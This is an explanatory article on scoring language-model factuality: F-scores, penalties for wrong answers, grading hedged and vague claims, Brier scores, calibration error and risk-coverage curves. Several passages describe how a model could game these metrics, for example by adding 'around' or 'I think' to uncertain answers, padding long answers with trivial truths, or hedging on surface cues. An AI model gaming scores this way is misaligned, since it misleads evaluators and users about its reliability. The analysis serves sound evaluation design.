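SimpleQA was one of the first widely used benchmarks to separate wrong answers from abstentions. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered the question independently. A question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, so the questions are hard by design. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the full set of 4,326 have faults, such as more than one correct answer.

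Their single-number summary is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong ones and $D$ declined, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{2C + 2W + D}$$

A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so a wrong answer lowers the score more. A and B nearly tie, at 0.526 and 0.533.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure of its answer. The formula in fact rewards much wilder guesses. As with an extra claim under F1@K below its target length, an extra answer raises the expected score whenever

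$$p > \frac{F}{2}$$

GPT-4o had an F-score of 0.384, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised it. For Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 0.082, a 4% chance was enough. Setting $t = F/2$ in the penalty formula gives

$$L = \frac{F}{2-F}$$

The F-score therefore acts like a penalty of about 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Claude 3 Haiku. The penalty never exceeds 1, and it is smallest for the models that can answer the fewest questions correctly, which could give the most wrong answers.

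Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, the first author of the *Nature* paper, with pointing out the problem. They describe an alternative, a fixed penalty, which avoids this problem but requires someone to choose a "somewhat arbitrary" number. The table applies penalties of 1 and 9 to four of the models they tested in 2024, with all figures given per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | L = 1 | L = 9 |
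|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168.0 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score but scores clearly lower at $L = 1$. At $L = 9$, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first because it declined three-quarters of the questions, even though it gave the fewest correct answers. Every penalized score in the table is negative, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and beaten all four. A model must be right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts to get a positive score at $L = 9$, and Wei and colleagues found no model that met this threshold.

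The F-score is still used. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, applies it to SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, and describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal". That description is fair, but it leaves out how much guessing the formula encourages.

### Choosing a penalty for a real use

$L$ is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right answer does, with both measured against getting no answer. Suppose the engineer who tests every lead spends 5 minutes on each test, and a good lead saves an hour. A good lead gains 55 minutes and a bad one loses 5, so $L$ is 1/11 and the threshold is about 0.08. For the clerk who copies answers into patient records, suppose a correct answer saves 10 minutes of looking things up and a wrong one takes an average of 5 hours to find and repair. $L$ is then 30 and the threshold is about 0.97, before counting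 any harm to patients.

Abstaining can also harm the user. If the user has nowhere else to look, abstaining is worse, so a right answer gains more compared with abstaining and a wrong answer loses less, which lowers $L$.

The two models tie when $50 - 40L = 40 - 10L$, which gives $L = 1/3$.

| Penalty L | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | A |
| 1/3 | 36.7 | 36.7 | A or B |
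| 1 | 10 | 30 | B |
| 3 | −70 | 10 | B |
| 9 | −310 | −50 | neither |

A attempts 40 more questions than B and gets 10 more right, so its extra answers are worth having only if a 25% success rate is good enough. The AMC contests use this threshold, and their marking scheme would give both models 315 points. In general, two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the difference in their correct answers divided by the difference in their wrong ones.

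The engineer should choose A. The clerk would still prefer B to A, but only 80% of B's answers are right, so once $L$ passes 4 they are worse than no answers. At $L = 30$, the clerk should look everything up. B's negative score shows this, but a ranking of the models would not.

Even within one product, the right penalty varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The direction of the error can also matter, since overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences. An evaluator could set a separate penalty for each group of questions, which would test whether a model can identify when errors are serious. Kalai and colleagues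 see value in this but note that the different harms are difficult to assess.

If the penalty is unstated, a model can lose marks by assuming the wrong one. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, 60% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the remaining 30. Its developer can have it answer all the questions, only those where its chance of being right is above 50%, or only those where it is above 90%.

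| Policy | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | **62** | 24 | −280 |
| Answer above 50% | 56 | 14 | 56 | **42** | −70 |
| Answer above 90% | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | **20** |

Each policy scores highest at one penalty, although the model's knowledge is the same under each policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that no model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always correct. The preprint proposes stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. An evaluator who can't change the questions can still publish scores at several penalties, which can be calculated from the three counts alone.

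Faults in the questions limit how high the penalty can be set. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly gets 97 marks and 3 undeserved penalties per 100 questions. It scores 94 at $L = 1$ and 70 at $L = 9$. Above about $L = 32$ its score is negative, and a model that declines every question would rank higher with a score of 0.

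## Scoring hedged and vague claims

Suppose a model writes "She was probably born in 1912" about a woman born in 1913. The year is wrong, but the word "probably" signals uncertainty. An evaluator can choose between four policies for scoring such a sentence. The table shows the sentence's mark under each policy if an unhedged wrong answer loses one mark, and the mark it would get if she had been born in 1912.

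| Policy | Born in 1913 | Born in 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge | −1 | 1 |
| Treat the sentence as an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Give partial credit | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score the stated confidence | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The partial-credit marks are one choice among many. The confidence marks come from the Brier rule, with "probably" counted as 70%. They are not comparable with the other rows because the Brier scale runs from 0 to 1.

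The right way to score a hedged error depends on what readers do with the hedge. If a model wrongly says "probably 1912" and a clerk enters only "1912" in a database, the error is as bad as if the model had stated it flatly. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident error, so an error with a suitable hedge is only a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

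Their case depends on how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid errors. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model would be more confident in the right one 71% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even when the 71% was raised to 85%, the top of the range they found in earlier studies, it had to withhold about 28%. Hedging keeps those answers available, which is a good reason to give hedges some credit if readers notice them.

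### How benchmarks grade hedges

SimpleQA mostly ignores hedges. Wei and colleagues' instructions for its grader include sample answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The grader should mark "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct, and a reply that one of them may be called James, with advice to check, as incorrect. "She was probably born in 1912" would therefore be marked incorrect if she was born in another year.

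If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. By the same logic, "around 1912" could avoid the penalty given to "probably 1912", although the two mean much the same thing. A model could exploit this by writing "around" before every low-confidence number.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, changed the rule for replies that list several candidates. The original instructions grade "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" as incorrect. The new ones grade it as not attempted, unless the reply settles on one candidate, which the grader then marks as usual. The change was meant to ensure that listing guesses is never rewarded. It does that, but it is also more lenient than the original rule, since SimpleQA's F-score penalizes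 an abstention less than an error.

It can be hard to tell whether a reply is an attempt to answer. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years Burt, a character in the TV show *Severance*, had worked in his department. The answer is 7, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact number. This sounds like an abstention but makes a false claim about the show. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that the grader also too often labeled irrelevant answers and garbled text as not attempted.

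Where this boundary is drawn can change a score considerably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two ways of recognizing abstentions: having a language model judge the whole reply, and checking the reply's first sentence for an abstention phrase. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 differed by 0.27 marks per question between the two methods.

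Google's FACTS suite includes short questions that models must answer from memory. It grades the answers by SimpleQA's scheme with small changes, including an extra label for cases where the grader is unsure. *SimpleQA Verified* has a column headed "Hedged", and *The FACTS Leaderboard* publishes a "hedging rate" beside accuracy for these questions and for another set that allows web search. Both the column and the rate count abstentions, not hedged wording, so a model that uses "probably" in every answer could have a hedging rate of zero. On the questions answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 57.0% and a hedging rate of 1.9%, while GPT-5 had 55.7% and 13.3%. GPT-5 has the higher F-score (59.7 against 57.6) despite its lower accuracy because it abstained more often.

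*ABISS* (2026) tests systems that turn questions into database queries. Its accuracy measure accepts results with extra columns, so a system can hedge by returning more than the question asked for and still be marked fully correct. Hedges make up 4.7% of the correct answers to ambiguous questions overall, but 29.9% for one kind of ambiguity. The paper concludes that accuracy on that kind "partly rewards hedging" and also publishes scores that count hedges as wrong.

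An evaluator who treats hedged answers as abstentions only when they are wrong creates a worse loophole. Model A from the first section had 50 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. If it added "I think" to every answer, it would keep its 50 right answers and turn its 40 errors into abstentions. Its net score would rise from 0.10 to 0.50 and its hallucination rate would fall from 0.80 to zero, although its answers would otherwise be the same. An evaluator who treats hedges as abstentions has to do so for right answers too.

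### Partial credit

Kalai and colleagues grade answers only as correct, incorrect or abstained, and leave hedges such as "I would guess" to future work. Hedging is never the best choice under the obvious partial-credit scheme, which gives a hedged answer half the mark if it is right and half the penalty if it is wrong. When a flat answer would score above zero on average, hedging halves the gain, and when it would score below zero, abstaining avoids the loss entirely.

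For hedging to pay, it has to reduce the penalty by a larger proportion than the reward. The marks in the opening table do this. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the average marks are:

- Flat answer: $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$
- Hedged answer: $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$
- Abstention: $0$

The model should abstain when $p$ is below 25%, hedge between 25% and 75%, and answer flatly above that. At 60%, for example, a flat answer earns 0.20 on average and a hedged one 0.35. But the same hedge covers both a 30% chance and a 70% chance of being right. An evaluator could add more grades of hedge, or ultimately let the model state a probability.

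### The Brier rule

The Brier rule, named after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, scores a stated probability $q$ against the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version where higher is better, the score is

$$1 - (q - o)^2$$

A model that says 70% earns 0.91 if it is right and 0.51 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is $p$, its expected score is

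$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)(1-q^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated probability $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p$. When $p = 0.7$, the expected score is therefore 0.79 if the model states 70%, 0.70 if it states 100% and 0.75 if it states 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true probability gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if any other stated probability gives a lower one.

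Dropping the square gives the rule $1 - |q - o|$, which looks reasonable but is not proper. A model with 70% confidence in a claim has an expected score of 0.58 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

The logarithm of the probability given to the true answer is also a strictly proper score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it for training but not for evaluation, because one forecast that gives the true answer zero probability makes the loss infinite.

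### Combining every penalty

The Brier rule is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Take the version in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns the threshold $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. A stated probability $q$ implies a decision at every threshold, which is to answer when $t$ is below $q$ and abstain when it is above. Averaging the marks over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

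$$\int_0^q o\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = q\,o + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{[1-(q-o)^2] + o}{2}$$

This score is the average of the Brier score and plain correctness. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.955 if right and 0.255 if wrong. Moon, citing statistical work from 1989 and 2016, notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores. An evaluator who cares most about high-stakes uses can give the high thresholds more weight, and the resulting score is still proper.

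One stated probability can replace a separate test at each penalty if the model would act on its stated confidence. The small open models that Moon tested mostly did not do so.

### Turning words into probabilities

Most replies use words such as "probably" instead of percentages, so the evaluator has to convert the words to numbers. The conversion greatly affects the score. If "probably" means 60%, the sentence about 1912 gets a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.51 at 70% and only 0.28 at 85%.

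Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 a short list of phrases with the probabilities that people assigned to them in a 1990 study, and had it estimate probabilities for other phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table from psycholinguistics that matches each hedge to a range of probabilities. Both methods assume that a model uses these phrases as people do.

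Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use no more than one hedge per sentence. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They defined the meaning of a hedge such as "perhaps" for each model as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge.

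These meanings were fairly stable within one dataset. For GPT-5, the confidence behind a word, estimated from one set of questions, was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on other datasets. Different hedges also had similar average confidence. Most models ranked their expressions in roughly the same order across datasets, but largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B.

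A grader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it picks. An evaluator who controls the prompt can ask for a percentage instead of inferring one from the wording, though the percentage can still be wrong. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%.

### The facts and the model's own uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its hedges match the facts, so that about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true. Researchers call its hedges faithful if they match the model's own uncertainty, meaning that they reflect how consistently it gives the same answer.

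*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a way to measure faithfulness. The method splits a reply into assertions and compares how decisive each one sounds with the model's confidence in it. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the formula for a reply with $N$ assertions:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\text{dec}_n - \text{conf}_n|$$

Here $\text{dec}_n$ is the decisiveness of assertion $n$ and $\text{conf}_n$ is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", both values should be lower for the birth year than for the claim that he is an American politician.

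The two standards can give different results for the woman born in 1913. Suppose the evaluator asks the model for her birth year ten more times and again takes "probably" to mean 70%.

| Reply | Further answers that say 1912 | Faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was probably born in 1912" | 7 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| "She was probably born in 1912" | 10 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| "She was born in 1912" | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

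The unhedged false statement is perfectly faithful because the model gives the same answer every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They prefer faithfulness as a goal because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas calibration also requires that state to track the truth. They accept that better ways of reading a model's internals may find a more reliable signal of truth, but doubt that one exists for all rare facts.

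That makes faithfulness a sensible target for developers, but it does not measure factuality, because a model can be consistent about false claims. To decide how far to trust "probably 1912", a reader needs to know how often such claims are true.

### Hedges in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, each with its own hedge. Band and colleagues judge such an answer by the forecasts a reader makes from it. The reader, who may be a person or a language model, assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, using the text but no prior knowledge of the subject. The model that wrote the answer is linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated.

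They tested this with Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, they sampled many paragraphs and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the merged text would give roughly those odds. They trained Llama on these merged texts, then rewarded it when readers used its text to make good forecasts. Compared with a version trained only to be correct, this model had much lower calibration error and equal or better accuracy on trivia questions, with both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The model was also about as well calibrated as GPT-4, which has far more factual knowledge.

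Band and colleagues also checked biographies of 500 people claim by claim, although they had not trained the model to write biographies. They split each text into claims as FActScore does, assigned each claim a probability, and compared the probabilities with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Calibration improved again. Accuracy also rose, which surprised them, and they attribute the rise partly to the model making less precise claims. In its biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model is "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars and gives a 75% probability that he worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. It is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", although he was born in South Africa.

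Later work has focused on faithfulness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains models on replies whose hedges match how consistent the model's answers are, and *MetaFaith* aims for the same effect with prompts. Yona and colleagues consider both results promising, but in 2026 they still found that models typically sound confident when they are not. Separating true claims from false ones also remains difficult in long text. They cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini's confidence was higher for a correct biographical claim than for an incorrect one only 68 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

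### Vague answers

"She was born in the early twentieth century" can be true, but it doesn't give the year. SimpleQA's grader marks "more than 50k" as not attempted when the answer is 120,000, and would presumably do the same here. The benchmark avoids most such cases by specifying the level of detail in its questions, which ask "what year" or "which city" instead of "when" or "where".

Graders still need a margin of error for numbers. SimpleQA's original grader required a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so "124k" was correct for 120,000 and "113k" was not. Haas and colleagues instead wrote a range into each reference answer. They required an exact match for small counts and allowed about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. Percentages would not work for dates, since 1% of 1913 is 19 years. With the ranges, a reply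 that 8,333 UN volunteers served in 2019, when the reference is 8,282, changed from incorrect to correct. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4.

An answer scored with a margin is still either right or wrong. To give credit for a true but less specific answer, an evaluator can list acceptable answers at several levels of detail and assign a mark to each level. Suppose the year is worth 1 mark, the decade 0.6 and the part of the century 0.2, and a wrong answer at any level loses $L$. The last three columns show the average marks for a model with the stated chances of being right.

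| Answer | Chance of being right | Mark if right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| "The 1910s" | 80% | 0.6 | **0.48** | **0.28** | −1.32 |
| "The early twentieth century" | 98% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.02** |

The decade is the best answer at the two lower penalties, and it is right even though the model's best guess at the year is wrong. If only the exact year counted, the model would guess "1912" at $L = 0$ and abstain at $L = 1$, and the user would not learn the decade.

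The marks need a justification, and one option is to base them on how far an answer narrows the possibilities, as the weights in the Core filter do. If the woman could have been born in any year of the century, giving the year narrows 100 possibilities to 1, and giving the decade narrows them to 10. On a logarithmic scale, the decade is then worth half as much as the year. It might be worth more than that to a historian dating a letter, but it would be worth nothing to a passport office.

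If vague answers earn too much credit, a model can score well by answering "the twentieth century" for everyone it is asked about. FActScore makes this especially easy in long answers because it gives vague and precise claims the same weight. Adding confidence scores does not help, because a model can assign high confidence to a vague claim, such as that someone "had a profound impact", and be correct.

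### Why calibration error alone fails

Developers often use the expected calibration error to summarize how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, publishes this error beside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues report that the error exceeds 70% for most models.

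Calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, although every answer is false. A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the maximum error, although it never hallucinates. Yona et al. and Band et al. describe a less extreme failure, in which a model attaches its average accuracy to every answer. If it is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reader cannot use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

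The table compares these cases with a model that is also right 60% of the time but assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 30% to the other half, and whose accuracy in each half matches that confidence. The last column is the average over all thresholds derived above.

| Behavior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, says 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
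| Always right, says 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% right, always says 60% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 60% right, says 90% or 30% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Always right, says 100% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Brier score distinguishes the informative model from the one that always says 60%, but it gives a perfect score to the model that is always wrong. A model could get that score by giving an absurd birth year with 0% confidence. The average over thresholds prevents this, because an answer with 0% confidence earns only 0.50, the same score a model would get for declining every question. It also rewards a model for giving its best answer, because the expected score for honest confidence, $(1+p^2)/2$, rises with the chance $p$ of being right.

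Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks publish calibration error and the Brier score alongside accuracy. That would expose the model that is always wrong, since its accuracy is zero. But in long answers, padding can lower the calibration error just as it raises precision. If an answer has 20 claims and a calibration error of 0.20, adding 20 obvious truths, each stated with certainty, lowers the error to about 0.10.

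A model can game a faithfulness score in similar ways. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages 0.50 on the formula above by asserting everything flatly, but 0.75 by saying "there's a 50% chance" about everything. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to sound uncertain in response to simple cues, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. An evaluator can check for this by taking equally obscure questions and comparing how often the model hedges on those it answers consistently and on those where its answers vary. If it hedges equally often on both, its hedges reflect the topic and not its uncertainty.

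## Reporting accuracy together with coverage

Coverage and accuracy when attempted describe a model's test results at one confidence threshold, the level of confidence required before it answers. If its developer raised the threshold, the model would answer fewer questions and probably get a larger share of them right. Each threshold gives another pair of numbers, so a published pair is a single point on a curve. Model A from the first section answered 90 of 100 questions and got 56% of those right, while model B answered 50 and got 80% right. If A withheld its 40 least confident answers, it would have the same coverage as B. Its accuracy would match B's if 30 of the withheld answers were wrong and exceed B's if more were, but the published counts don't show which answers had the lowest confidence.

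### Building the curve from ten answers

The curve plots coverage against risk, which is the error rate among the answered questions, or one minus accuracy when attempted. To draw it, an evaluator needs an answer to every question and a confidence for each one. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. The evaluator ranks the ten answers by confidence, starts with the most confident and adds the others one at a time.

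| Answers given | Latest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 |

A user who can accept a risk of 0.2, or one error in five answers, can have 60% of the questions answered. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, reports coverage at a target risk in this way. A user who needs 80% of the questions answered has to accept a risk of 0.25. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9.

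The risk-coverage curve comes from research on selective prediction, which studies classifiers that may decline to classify an input. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits it to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks, using a procedure that chooses a confidence threshold to keep the risk below a set level.

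### The area under the curve

The usual one-number summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for $N$ answers, where $R_i$ is the risk when the model gives only its $i$ surest answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

A smaller area is better. The ten answers above have an area of 0.19. If the model's confidence were unrelated to correctness, both the risk at every coverage and the area would average 0.40. If all six right answers were ranked first, the area would be 0.11.

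The area under the risk-coverage curve gives every coverage level the same weight. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that it estimates the risk when the target coverage is picked at random. A help desk that has to answer nine in ten questions gains nothing from low risk at 10% coverage, but that low risk still improves the model's score.

The area also gives confident errors a very large weight, because an error near the top of the ranking raises the risk at every later step. Among ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that the area can therefore improve while both accuracy and the ranking get worse. This happens with two models that each answer ten questions:

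| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 10 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Area using error share | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Y has the better area even though it is less accurate and ranks its answers worse. The paper's remedy, shown in the last row, is to divide the errors at each step by all ten questions instead of only those answered so far, and this puts X ahead.

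### Knowing more and knowing what to withhold

A model can have a low risk because most of its answers are correct or because it withholds those likely to be wrong. Suppose one model's accuracy is 60% when it answers every question and 75% when it gives only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. For another model, the figures are 80% and 85%. The second model is more accurate at both coverages, but withholding answers raises its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 15 for the first.

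Comparing models at equal coverage removes the advantage a model gets just from declining more. The evaluator must also keep the answers the same to isolate a model's ability to choose which ones to withhold. Moon did this with 12 versions of small open models. Each model first answered every question under an instruction never to abstain, which revealed the answers it would otherwise have withheld. Moon then compared the model's own abstentions with those of a second method that withheld the same number of answers. The second method withheld the answers that the model, when asked, rated least likely to be correct.

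On average, the models' own choices discarded about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the second method did. The result varied from 29 fewer to 19 more and depended on how answers that differed between prompts were treated, so it is weak evidence that these models choose badly. Equal coverage also matters for calibration because, as Ravikumar points out, a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

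### How much answering gains

Under the scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error, a model with coverage $c$ and accuracy when attempted $a$ averages $ca + (1-c)t$. A model that always abstains gets $t$, so the gain from answering is

$$ca + (1-c)t - t = c\,(a - t)$$

At $t = 0.5$, the gain is 0.90 × (0.556 − 0.5) = 0.05 for A and 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.15 for B. These gains are half the models' net scores of 0.10 and 0.30. Higher coverage increases a model's gain only if its accuracy when attempted is above $t$.

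The formula also helps to explain why one policy beats another. In another of Moon's tests at $t = 0.5$, models that had to reply with an answer or "I abstain" answered only 7% of the questions, with an accuracy of 0.82. A program that released an answer whenever the model's adjusted confidence was above 0.5 answered 46%, with an accuracy of 0.71. The program gained 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the models. At equal coverage, Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between the two, so the program probably did better because it answered more questions, not because it chose them better.

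### Publishing scores over a range of penalties

In September 2026 Ravikumar proposed that benchmarks publish each model's score over a range of thresholds, so that readers can use the threshold that matches how bad an error is for them. Every scoring scheme that gives a right answer more than an abstention, and an abstention at least as much as an error, ranks models in the same order as one of the thresholds in this range. The earlier table of A's and B's marks at five penalties is a small example.

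Each model's gain over always abstaining is a straight line when plotted against $t$. The line starts at the model's accuracy, falls faster the higher the coverage, and reaches zero where $t$ equals accuracy when attempted. A's answers are therefore better than abstaining up to a threshold of 0.56, and B's up to 0.80. The plot adds no information beyond coverage and accuracy, but it makes it easy to see where the ranking changes and where both models become worse than always abstaining.

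Ravikumar applied this to the 2024 SimpleQA results. GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy but sixth at $t = 0.5$, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. Above a threshold of 0.47, no model scored better than always abstaining. Current models do much better, at least on other questions. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 scores better than always abstaining up to a threshold of about 0.87.

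Applying a range of penalties rescores the same replies, so it does not produce a risk-coverage curve. A model told that the threshold was 0.9 might give only its highest-confidence answers and score better than its line shows. Ravikumar recommends that new benchmarks also collect a confidence for every item, so that evaluators can draw a risk-coverage curve.

He also wants coverage broken down by subject and by group. A model may decline more medical questions in Swahili than in English because its Swahili answers would be less accurate, which is appropriate, or it may do so even when the questions are equally hard for it. Comparing accuracy on attempted questions of matched difficulty can help distinguish these cases, which overall coverage can't do.

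### Removing claims from long answers

In a long answer, a model can trade coverage for accuracy one claim at a time. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to delete uncertain claims until the answers meet a target error rate $\alpha$:

1. Human annotators label every claim in a set of $n$ answers, called the calibration set, as right or wrong.
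2. A scoring program rates its confidence in each claim, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same prompt contain it.
3. For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff that removes every wrong claim.
4. It sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 49 answers and a target error rate of 20%, that is the 40th.
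5. It deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff from each new answer, and a language model merges the remaining claims into a text.

The probability that a new answer then contains no wrong claims is at least $1-\alpha$. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 49 calibration prompts, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. That cutoff therefore has a 40-in-50 chance of being no higher than the chosen one. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more claims.

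The standard is stricter than factual precision because one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as an error. About 25% of GPT-4's biographies met it before filtering, and raising that share to about 80% required removing around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth produced a similar gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his date of birth and three award nominations but kept the outline of his career.

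The guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each prompt or topic. If two-thirds of the requested biographies are of famous people, 95% of those and only 50% of the others could be free of errors, and the average would still be 80%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

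The method also assumes that an answer is correct if every claim in it is correct. This assumption fails for a mathematical argument if the filter deletes a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

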